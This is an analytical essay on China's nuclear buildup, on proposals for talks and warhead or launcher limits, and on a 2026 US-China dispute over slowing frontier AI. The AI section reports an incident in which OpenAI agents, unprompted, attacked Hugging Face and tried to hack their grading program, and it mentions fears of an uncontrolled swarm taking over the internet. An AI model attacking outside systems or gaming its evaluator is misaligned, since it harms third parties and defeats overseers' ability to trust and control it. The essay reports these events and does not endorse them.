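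Senior Chinese figures have described an aim short of numerical parity. In 2012 Xi reportedly called for "asymmetric" counterbalance capabilities. Sun Mingfu, a professor at the Rocket Force's command college, wrote that China could make a strong enemy hesitate without matching its numbers. Zhang considers parity impossible for China, and Zhao finds that Beijing expects the United States to remain the superior nuclear power. Zhao thinks China's leaders are deciding step by step, with no fixed total in mind. Some of these statements are second-hand, and a secretive government could have an unannounced goal.

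China's production of fissile material may be a better guide to its plans than its speeches. The Economist reports that China's uranium enrichment has risen by 50 per cent since the start of 2025, far beyond civilian needs. If China also resumed making plutonium for weapons, it would probably be planning for more than about 1,000 warheads. Even then, outsiders would not know whether it intended to negotiate once it reached parity.

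### Beijing's own account

Beijing says that nothing fundamental has changed. Its November 2025 white paper, which Zhang quotes, claims that China keeps only a minimum force and "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". Officials have also denied any significant expansion and said they were modernising the arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons".

Every outside estimate contradicts China's denial that it is expanding its arsenal, and it is hard to see how more warheads make an arsenal safer. China's claim that it keeps only the minimum force it needs could still be true, because that minimum depends on its rival's forces. But Zhang's argument, the best available defence of that claim, relies on a change of adversary that made the old force inadequate. If Beijing said openly that its minimum had risen, and why, its claim would be easier to believe and Washington would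 have a better idea of what to offer.

The claim about a race is partly right. The American stockpile was shrinking slightly, so China was not matching an American nuclear buildup. Beijing would have to justify its arsenal's growth by pointing to missile defences, conventional weapons or a more hostile United States.

### What American cuts would have done

The explanations lead to very different predictions about American restraint:

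| China's main aim | Likely effect of American warhead cuts | What might slow the buildup more |
|---|---|---|
| To survive a first strike | Some reassurance, if the cuts made Chinese missiles harder to destroy | Limits on missile defence and precision weapons |
| To change American policy | Possible proof that the buildup works | A political settlement, on terms Beijing has not defined |
| To shield a war over Taiwan | Little, or an easier task for China | Less risk of war over Taiwan |
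| To reach parity | A nearer goal, but also a lower one | A common ceiling |

Concern about whether China's arsenal could survive an attack is the best support for the argument that the leader should cut first, though the most useful American concession might not be a cut in warheads. Carnegie Endowment's *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020) proposes that Washington study how to separate defences aimed at North Korea from those that affect China. Zhang expects the extent of the buildup to depend heavily on American decisions about missile defences and counterforce weapons, which are designed to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

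In *Risks of Racing*, Tiedens (2026) finds Chinese and Russian threat perceptions "relatively inelastic" because of domestic factors and long-standing distrust. If so, American restraint would reassure Beijing less than Zhang's argument implies, but an American buildup might also alarm it less.

If China's goal is parity with the United States, American cuts could limit its buildup. China could stop at 1,000 deployed warheads if Washington had cut to 1,000, but would otherwise have to keep building. The risk is that China would reach 1,000 and continue.

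Zhao's political explanation creates a harder problem, because Beijing wants the United States to move first on policy rather than warheads. He reports that Chinese officials increasingly want to stabilise the political relationship before discussing nuclear weapons. China's official list of core interests, last published in 2011, includes its political system, national reunification and the conditions for economic development. Beijing has not said which American policies would have to change. It suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute that warhead cuts could not have resolved.

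### Condition or delay

Fu's condition was sincere if China would have joined the talks once the United States had met it. Nobody could test this, because he chose a condition that he expected Washington to reject. China was building silo fields in the meantime, so the refusal gained it time to expand its arsenal, but that may not have been the purpose. A government that feared for its second-strike capability would also have kept building until the larger powers cut their arsenals.

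Fu may have meant what he said even if the military had other plans. Zhao describes a system so closed that many Chinese nuclear experts learned of the silos from foreign researchers. It is not public whether Fu's department knew about the silos in July 2020.

Some evidence supports a more cynical reading. Feng, in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, argued just before the Shenzhen summit that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue to win concessions. He thought Xi might ask Trump and Putin to cut first, knowing that they were unlikely to agree. War on the Rocks' *Lost in Translation* describes a May 2026 report in which a research institute under China's Ministry of State Security called relations with Washington a "strategic stalemate". Mao used that term in 1938 for the stage of a long war when the weaker side builds strength during a pause. But the institute was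 writing about the whole relationship, six years after Fu spoke, so its report is weak evidence of Fu's motives.

A specific American offer would be a much better test of whether China's condition is sincere. If it is, and Washington proposed a particular cut or a limit on missile defence, China should be able to say what it would give in return. If China is playing for time, it would be more likely to raise a new objection or keep "drastic" undefined. And if China joined talks after reaching parity in deployed warheads, without any American cuts, its argument that the leader should cut first would look like cover for its years of building.

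Even a clear answer might not convince the other side. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, September 2026) attributes much of the present danger to "widening perception gaps rather than deliberate strategic design". Mainstream Chinese analysts call a nuclear strategy aggressive if it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats or aims to win a nuclear war. They think this describes American policy but not China's. American strategists assume that China, like any nuclear power, would use nuclear threats to gain what it could. Each government regards its own weapons as a response to the other's.

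If Xi wants a larger arsenal to discourage containment and political pressure, as Zhao found in 2024, he is using nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear threats, which Chinese analysts define as aggressive when the United States does it.

Such gaps in understanding can make real fears look like pretexts. When the United States prepared to place a THAAD missile defence battery in South Korea in 2016, Chinese technical experts believed its radar would help American defences against China's long-range missiles, but Washington thought Beijing was knowingly exaggerating. In 2020, Beijing was similarly suspicious of Washington's invitation to Vienna. Better understanding could reduce such mistakes, but it would not resolve the conflict over Taiwan. Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements in the foreseeable future.

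### Where the explanations overlap

Most of these motives can coexist. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* sees the buildup as an attempt to improve survivability, offset American advantages and control escalation at the same time. Zhao similarly thinks that some of the new weapons strengthen retaliation, others are meant for a regional war and others mainly display power. The motives differ mainly in where they would lead China to stop. A force built for secure retaliation has a natural limit, even if that limit shifts with American defences. Zhao warns that the political aim of earning American respect has no such limit, because nobody can say how many warheads it would take.

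China's arsenal of 620 warheads is consistent with all four explanations, since each requires a force that can survive an attack and reach the United States. The explanations would be easier to tell apart if the arsenal grew to 1,000 warheads or more, particularly if China resumed producing plutonium for weapons or kept building after American defences had stopped growing. The internal papers from 2015 and 2016 might show which reason mattered most at the start, but they are secret and might not contain a single answer. Zhao thinks Xi gave the armed forces a broad instruction to grow stronger and left much of the detail to officers who had every incentive to exceed it.

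## What Beijing has agreed to discuss since 2021

In January 2022 China joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France in a statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first agreed on those words in 1985. The five governments also said they wanted a world without nuclear weapons, but none of them had to count, disclose or limit anything. Beijing's public position has changed little since. It will discuss how a nuclear war might start and make promises about that, but it will not negotiate over the size of its arsenal.

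Officials of the same five states, including China, have met since 2010 in the P5 process, a series of informal and infrequent talks about nuclear doctrine and forces. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that these talks have produced no tangible results on arms control.

### A single round of talks with Washington

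American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 for what China called "consultations" on arms control and non-proliferation. The Americans asked for more openness about China's arsenal and for steps to reduce strategic risks, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The two sides reportedly made little progress. In July 2024 China broke off the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

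Washington treats risk reduction as most urgent when relations are bad, because a crisis is most likely then, while Beijing sees it as something to offer once relations have improved. Washington has not been consistent, however. It broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine and so, like Beijing, gave up talks about avoiding nuclear war to protest about something else.

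### Promises about use

China's own main proposal is that all five states adopt its policy of no first use. The United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, though only in extreme circumstances that threaten its vital interests or those of its allies, as Zhao explains. A joint pledge would therefore require a substantial concession from Washington and almost none from Beijing, which has already made the pledge. The American request for openness would require more of China, which has never published the size of its arsenal, than of the United States, which lived for years with New START's declarations and inspections.

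ECFR notes that critics call the no-first-use proposal unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. Inspectors can't verify a country's intentions, but they could check whether it stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as China traditionally did. Separate storage would make a sudden first strike harder. But the Pentagon believes that China is loading its silos and moving towards launching on warning. If so, China is giving up the storage practice that would best have supported its proposal.

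In November 2024, four months after China suspended the arms control talks, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls the statement helpful because it eased fears of automated launch decisions and proved that major powers could agree on the subject. But the two leaders created no way to check compliance. The agreement also covers only the final decision, so a human can still order a launch because of a mistaken warning from an AI system.

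### The end of New START and the exchange in Geneva

China refused three-way talks again in August 2025. New START expired on 5 February 2026, after Trump declined Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits for another year. Trump called instead for a "new, improved and modernised treaty". On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, presented his government's plan to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He accused China of using the legally binding limits on America and Russia to expand its own arsenal "at a historic pace", NDTV reported.

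DiNanno had made the opposite of the leader-first argument, saying that the leaders had held back and China had used the time to catch up. The dates fit, but the restraint was narrower than he implied. New START limited deployed warheads but let the United States keep thousands more in storage. Without the treaty, Washington could have loaded many of those onto missiles and bombers, and it is hard to see how that would have slowed China. More deployed American warheads would have given Beijing more to fear if it was worried about a disarming strike, and a higher number to match if it wanted parity in deployed warheads. DiNanno's complaint that China had accepted no limits in return was better founded.

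Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, replied that his country "would not participate in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage". Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, used the same qualification that month when he called the American request "neither fair nor reasonable", according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*. "At this stage" leaves open the possibility that China will negotiate later, but neither man explained what would have to change first.

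Russia's ambassador wanted Britain and France included in any new talks. His British counterpart, David Riley, answered that Britain kept only a minimum deterrent and that negotiators should concentrate on "those states with the largest nuclear arsenals", and he named China as one of them. Britain, whose arsenal is smaller than China's, was making the same argument to Beijing that Beijing has made to Washington for decades.

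### Quiet contacts in 2026

DiNanno told a senator in March that American engagement with the other four powers was "ongoing", but gave no details. Thomas Countryman, the former State Department official who had criticised the 2019 demand, complained of "very little creativity or initiative" in Washington, Moscow or Beijing. On 29 April Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told a conference of Non-Proliferation Treaty members that the United States had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" for first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that Washington had delivered anything in writing.

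Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the flight home he told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response", but he did not want to say that anyone had committed to anything. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. He announced that the two presidents wanted "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House repeated the phrase two days later.

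American arms controllers usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side would gain by striking first. Davenport points out that Beijing was using the term for the whole relationship, including politics and trade. Their shared use of the phrase therefore did not amount to an agreement about weapons.

Trump also told Fox News that he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan, which Reuters had valued at $14 billion, and called it "a very good negotiating chip". China had blamed such sales for the end of the 2023 talks. American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026. The pause and the meetings would fit Zhao's view that Beijing wants to settle political disputes before it discusses nuclear weapons, but nobody has shown that the pause led to the meetings.

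Accounts of what the officials discussed partly conflict. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) cites American officials who told *The Wall Street Journal* in September that the talks covered China's growing arsenal and the alleged nuclear test of June 2020. CNN reported on 6 October that Washington had discussed visits by each country to the other's test site, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied proposing any. Allowing foreign visitors at a Chinese test site would be a real departure from Beijing's secrecy, though they would learn little about how many warheads China has.

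Officials of the five powers met in New York that same week, and no government has described the result. On 8 October Yeaw repeated the testing charge at a public event that several diplomats found "confrontational". By then Washington was asking China to cooperate on test monitoring while publicly accusing it of cheating. The event gave Chinese officials an easy reason to stay away, though Washington may have good grounds for the accusation.

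### The fourth point of the Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three points cover United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated the sentence from 1985 and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

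The wording favours Beijing on almost every point. The three governments promised a dialogue, which, unlike a negotiation, need not aim for an agreement. They will try to reduce nuclear risks rather than the number of weapons. The other half of the promise covers proliferation, which normally means the spread of weapons to more countries, so it concerns states such as Iran and North Korea more than the three arsenals. The leaders set no date or place, named no delegations and gave no numbers. They also dropped the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which all three countries had endorsed in 2022. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged afterwards that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

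Beijing wanted a pledge of no first use and a call for the largest arsenals to shrink first, but the declaration contains neither. According to CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy*, Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and mechanisms to prevent crises and miscalculation, but the leaders did not formally set these up.

The clearest change is in the format of talks. In 2020 China refused to send diplomats to a three-way meeting with the United States and Russia in Vienna. Six years later its president promised a three-way dialogue on nuclear matters, which was a small gain for Trump. The promise left out Britain and France, although China had long preferred to include them.

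The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement, released before the meeting, also omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. China probably has not dropped the condition. Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, told CNA after the summit that China could not reduce its arsenal unless the other two made substantial cuts first. Xi also had no reason to embarrass his two guests by repeating the condition.

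### Trump's figure of 2,000

Trump's account is stronger evidence that the condition still stands. He told Fox News on the morning of the summit that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese replied, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" He called that "a hard thing" for him to do.

No Chinese official has confirmed the exchange, and Trump is often imprecise about numbers. If he reported it correctly, Beijing has privately specified the size of the "drastic" cut it demands in public and has offered to stop its buildup in return. That would be its most specific offer since Huang Hua made a similar one in 1982. Huang asked for a 50 per cent cut, and removing 2,000 warheads from the American stockpile of 3,700 would be a cut of 54 per cent. It would also mean Beijing is more willing to discuss numbers in private than its spokesmen suggest.

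The meaning of the offer would depend on which warheads counted:

- If retired warheads counted, the United States could supply 1,342 of the 2,000 from weapons it already plans to dismantle. At the 2023 rate of 69 a year, dismantling all 2,000 would take 29 years.
- If only the military stockpile counted, Washington could give up the 1,930 warheads it holds in reserve and just 70 of those it has deployed. It would lose its means of quickly enlarging the deployed force, but the force that could strike China tomorrow would hardly change.
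- If only deployed warheads counted, the demand would be impossible, because the United States has about 1,770.

American officials could have asked which of these China had in mind and how it would prove that it had stopped building, but there is no public sign that they did. Washington would also have had to consider Russia's arsenal, since an American stockpile of 1,700 warheads would face a Russian one of 4,400.

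### First step or failure

Critics saw little value in the declaration. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, published in Newsweek, Croucher (2026) compared the leaders' areas of agreement to notes on an index card that belonged in the trash. Kimball called the summit a missed opportunity and the promised dialogue "useful but woefully insufficient", since the P5 process already exists for the same purpose.

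In the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*, Bonnie Glaser agreed that arms reductions were unlikely but thought a risk reduction dialogue was achievable. It could cover crisis communication, nuclear doctrine, new technologies and each government's fear that another will resume nuclear testing. Daniel Salisbury of the International Institute for Strategic Studies also thought risk reduction was a more realistic start than cuts, and added missile defence and weapons in space to the possible subjects. Both would interest Beijing, which has complained about American missile defences for years.

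The two camps disagree mainly about what usually follows such texts. The record supports the critics, because China has discussed nuclear risks with four other powers in the P5 process since 2010 while its arsenal grew. The optimists point to the personal involvement of the three leaders, which the P5 process never had. Presidents can overrule cautious ministries, but only if they return to the subject.

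The Business Times' *Three tests after the Trump-Xi-Putin meeting* proposed a practical test, which was whether the governments soon announced a date, a venue and named negotiators. Wang Yi had promised that the three countries would stay in contact at working level, but on 4 December CNA's *Putin not expected to attend G20 talks in Florida* reported that they had announced no follow-up. Trump said the same day that he did not expect Putin at the Group of 20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that Russia would send someone else. He still expected to meet Xi there alone, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026). A second meeting of all three leaders that month was therefore unlikely. Two weeks is a short time to arrange nuclear talks, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about whether they will ever take place.

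### Warhead limits for unequal arsenals

If talks did turn to limits, negotiators would need a design acceptable both to a country with 620 warheads and to countries with 3,700 and 4,400. The table applies four simple designs to the military stockpiles of January 2026.

| Design | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | cuts 2,700 | cuts 3,400 | may add 380 |
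| Everyone cuts a quarter | 3,700 to 2,775 | 4,400 to 3,300 | 620 to 465 |
| Everyone freezes | stays at 3,700 | stays at 4,400 | stays at 620 |
| The United States cuts 2,000 and China freezes | 3,700 to 1,700 | 4,400, unless it also cuts | stays at 620 |

An equal ceiling would give China the equality that Fu Cong demanded in 2020 and room to grow. Under a ceiling of 1,000 warheads, China could build everything the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030. The United States would get a firm limit on China's arsenal but would have to give up nearly three-quarters of its own. A higher ceiling would avoid those cuts but restrain China less. Under New START's old limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could deploy its entire stockpile and build another 930.

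Proportional cuts look fair and would suit the larger powers best, because the ratios between the arsenals would stay the same. Beijing could object, as it could to halving every arsenal, that the smaller state would lose a far larger share of the warheads it could land in retaliation. In the earlier hypothetical example, a state with 300 warheads would land two or three instead of ten after a one-quarter cut, while a state with 1,500 would still land about 92 instead of 130.

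Kimball proposes a freeze in which the five powers would stop enlarging their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to put more warheads on the ones they have. The United States and Russia would meanwhile negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze in 2026 would leave China with about 380 fewer warheads by 2030 than the Pentagon forecasts. It would also require a real concession from the United States, which could otherwise nearly double its deployed force by loading as many reserve warheads as possible onto its missiles and bombers.

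The freeze would still be hard for Beijing to accept. China has about 34 deployed warheads, though that estimate is very uncertain. A promise not to deploy more would fix the ratio of US to Chinese deployed warheads at roughly 52 to 1 and leave hundreds of expensive Chinese silos empty. Beijing might prefer a freeze on stockpiles, which would let it load the warheads it already owns. Washington would then have to accept a rise in China's deployed force from a few dozen warheads to several hundred.

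All four designs would be hard to verify. New START's inspectors never counted stored warheads, and China keeps most of its warheads in tunnels and depots. To check a limit on stockpiles, foreign inspectors would have to enter those depots or rely on declarations they couldn't fully test. Even a high ceiling would require this, because nobody can tell whether a country has 900 warheads or 1,100 without some idea of where they are.

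A limit on deployed warheads is easier to check by sampling. Suppose that a share f of a country's missiles secretly carry too many warheads, and that inspectors open n missiles at random. The chance that they catch at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

New START allowed up to ten inspections a year at active bases, with one missile opened each time. If one missile in ten broke the rules, ten inspections would have a 65 per cent chance of catching the cheating, and twenty over two years would have an 88 per cent chance. A small number of inspections would therefore deter large-scale cheating, though not small violations. But inspectors first need a list of all the missiles and their locations, and China regards that list as a danger to its survival.

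### A shared limit on launchers

New START's limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers for each side might avoid much of this difficulty. According to Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on China's arsenal, China would probably stay below that number even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. ECFR, which reports his observation, suggests that all three countries could voluntarily keep to the limit.

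The figures support his argument. SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists estimate that China has 475 ICBM launchers, 72 submarine tubes and about 20 nuclear-capable bombers, which adds up to about 567. The Pentagon's higher count of ICBM launchers would bring the total to 642. In its last declaration, in 2023, the United States reported 662 deployed missiles and bombers. No country would have to destroy anything, and China would join as an equal instead of accepting a lower limit.

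The United States would gain its first limit on China's long-range forces. China could add between 58 and 133 launchers, depending on whose count is right, but it could not build and fill another 320 silos as it began to do in 2020. The United States could deploy no more than about 38 additional missiles and bombers, which might trouble planners who worry about fighting Russia and China at once.

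A launcher limit would also leave much uncontrolled. If China could make enough plutonium, it could put three warheads on each missile in its desert silos and reach a stockpile of about 1,420 warheads. The United States could load its reserve warheads onto missiles it already has. The limit would not cover the 300 launchers for the DF-26, because that missile's range is too short. The limit would do more to prevent another surprise like the silo fields than to end the buildup.

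ECFR's analysis warns that such an agreement could become unstable without formal verification. The warning is fair, but at present it applies less than it would to a warhead limit. If China has fewer than 700 launchers, it can't have more than 700 loaded ones, and satellites can count silos and submarine tubes without anyone looking inside. Truck-mounted missiles are harder to count because China can move and hide them. Verification would become much harder if China built more than 700 launchers and claimed that some were empty. Outsiders already disagree about how many of the existing silos hold missiles.

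### Missile defence in exchange for warheads

A cap on launchers would not touch the American defences that Beijing says it fears. The second-strike formula gives a rough idea of what limits on those defences might be worth. If a state wants A warheads to reach their targets, it needs

N = (A + D) / s

warheads ready on long-range missiles. Every additional warhead that the defences can stop therefore obliges it to hold another 1/s. When one in ten survives a first strike, that means ten more, so the United States could in theory remove China's need for 200 warheads by giving up the ability to intercept 20.

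Washington gains less from the exchange as China's missiles become harder to destroy. If one in five survived an attack, the same American concession would reduce the number of warheads China needs by only 100. China's new silos and early warning satellites have probably increased the share that would survive, so an offer on missile defence might have secured more from Beijing in 2019 than it would now.

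The United States would lose some of its protection against North Korea, and Trump would have to give up parts of Golden Dome. China would lose warheads that it could replace only slowly if Washington later abandoned the agreement, as it did the ABM Treaty in 2002. Each side could count the other's large radars and interceptor silos from space but could not easily verify how well an interceptor works, so a treaty would have to limit the number of interceptors and not their quality. Space-based sensors would further complicate a treaty because the same satellites can serve missile defence and ordinary early warning.

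The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026), an article giving a Chinese perspective, argues that Washington criticises China for avoiding dialogue but has never taken Chinese concerns seriously. This complaint about Washington is largely justified on missile defence. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea expected no limits on it, and the American government has since planned a much larger system. But Beijing has made its concerns easy to ignore because it has never said how many warheads it would give up for a particular limit on interceptors. The offer that Trump described concerned American warheads rather than missile defences.

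### Notice of missile launches

The most modest design is a launch notification agreement, which sets no limits on weapons. Each country tells the other before it fires certain missiles or space rockets, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The United States and Russia have such an agreement, as do China and Russia, but China and the United States do not. China nevertheless gave Washington and other governments advance notice of its two long-range tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

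By announcing missile tests in advance, each country would give up little more than some secrecy about their timing, and the benefit is growing. A Chinese commander who expects to hear of an attack three or four minutes after launch, and who has less than half an hour to respond, would want to know that a detected missile is a scheduled test. Verification would be almost automatic because early warning satellites detect launches and would soon reveal any that a government had not announced. The satellites could not confirm what a missile was carrying, so notices would help against accidents but not against a government that disguised an attack as a test.

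ECFR's analysis also recommends that China set up a counterpart to the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange such messages day and night. Washington used its centre on 11 September 2001 to assure Moscow that US forces had gone on alert for defensive reasons. Britain and France already announce their launches voluntarily under an international code of conduct, so they could join with little difficulty. Their participation might make the arrangement easier for Beijing to accept.

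China has given notice of tests voluntarily but has so far rejected calls for a new binding agreement. Without one, Beijing can choose which tests to announce and can stop giving notice whenever it is angry with Washington, as it stopped the arms control talks in 2024. The Americans want the notices to continue during exactly those periods.

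## The 2026 dispute over who should slow frontier AI

In the nuclear dispute, the United States asked China to accept limits, and China told the United States to cut first. The AI dispute began with an American asking his own industry to slow down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but he also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Most of the Chinese replies focused on the second aim.

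### A slowdown limited by the lead

In January, Amodei told the World Economic Forum that slowing down was impossible because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he thought that American companies could slow down, but that those rivals limited how far.

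Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet.

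He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, he argued, they could use the time to make a serious failure much less likely.

Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, does not mean stopping training. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

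1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
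3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with attention to verification.

For the second step, Amodei wanted to limit any slowdown in democratic countries to what would preserve the American lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). He also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

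That ceiling is low if the lead is small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind. If American companies took an extra year to reach a critical level of capability, and China kept its present speed, Chinese companies would get there five or six months before them. The present lead is therefore too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. He needs a longer lead, a Chinese slowdown or both, so his measures against China are essential to his plan. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies gain a good deal from following American ones. ChinaTalk's analyst estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind, and expects an American slowdown to slow them too.

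Amodei was asking the leader to restrain itself and still keep its lead, whereas Huang Hua and Fu Cong had wanted American nuclear cuts because they would narrow the gap. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

### Chips and distillation

Amodei urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent chips they are not allowed to buy (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

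His other target was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company can legitimately use its own best model to train a cheaper one, but American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

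The American and Chinese governments joined the dispute in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the American government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled US models to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China denied that its developers had used distillation unfairly and threatened to retaliate against any penalties, as Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

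President Trump's policy was looser than the one Amodei wanted. He kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China the less advanced Nvidia H200, which Beijing avoided to develop its own industry. His administration had not cracked down harder on smuggling through Southeast Asia or imposed sanctions over distillation. NDTV attributes some of this caution to China's control of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. China therefore has some leverage over the controls, whereas in the nuclear dispute of 2020 it had little to withhold from Washington beyond attendance at talks.

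Anthropic had argued earlier that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation. With a lead of that size, American companies could spend an extra year on safety without falling behind. But Chinese officials were unlikely to welcome a plan to lock in their country's disadvantage, even if it was meant to make time for safety research.

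In an arms control bargain, each side gives up something that the other fears. Amodei offered China no relief from export controls, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In 2019, George Perkovich asked what China would get for taking part in nuclear talks, and the same question applies here. Amodei has a better answer than American officials did then, since China would also suffer if an American company lost control of a dangerous model. But this gives Beijing a much stronger reason to want American companies to slow down than to slow its own.

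### The replies from Beijing

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. He called for open and inclusive development of AI. In the remarks newspapers quoted, he did not discuss whether AI was advancing too quickly or which country should slow down first.

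The commerce ministry went further and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan, who took the remark from the state newspaper Global Times, points out that the ministry was treating one executive's essay as White House policy. The slowdown was not White House policy, since Trump had rejected the idea the day before, but the ministry had a better case on chips, because the American government does restrict their sale to China.

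China Daily, which the state also owns, called the appeal "self-serving" in an editorial the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had backed Amodei, and the editorial described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their proposal to a club that writes its rules before deciding whom to invite. It argued that a safety framework without China could not be global, and welcomed the AI talks the two governments were planning.

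This complaint about exclusion differs from China's position on nuclear weapons. China did not attend the 2020 nuclear talks in Vienna, but the editorial sought a place for it in discussions of AI. The contrast may not last if those discussions turn to binding limits, because joining a discussion of safety standards would commit China to much less than negotiating over its arsenal. Amodei had also provided for talks with China, but his plan lets democratic countries settle their own standards without it.

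The experts quoted in Global Times gave their own views, though the paper chose whom to quote. Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, saw a contradiction in asking for China's eventual cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and models. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said companies that find it harder to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down". Huang Hua made much the same point about the superpowers in 1982.

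Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". OpenAI and Anthropic had briefly halted some of their training that summer, for their own reasons. It is still reasonable to suspect a commercial motive, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and would benefit from a slowdown that also held back its cheaper Chinese competitors, but such a motive would not make Amodei's evidence about the dangers false.

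In a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Mint (2026), researchers at China's top AI companies said they still trailed American laboratories by months or more, and some regarded an existential threat as a distant concern. The reporters concluded that the people who build and regulate China's leading models would not slow down while America refined its own. This conclusion is the closest any of the reporting comes to Fu Cong's condition, but it is in the reporters' words, not those of a Chinese official or engineer.

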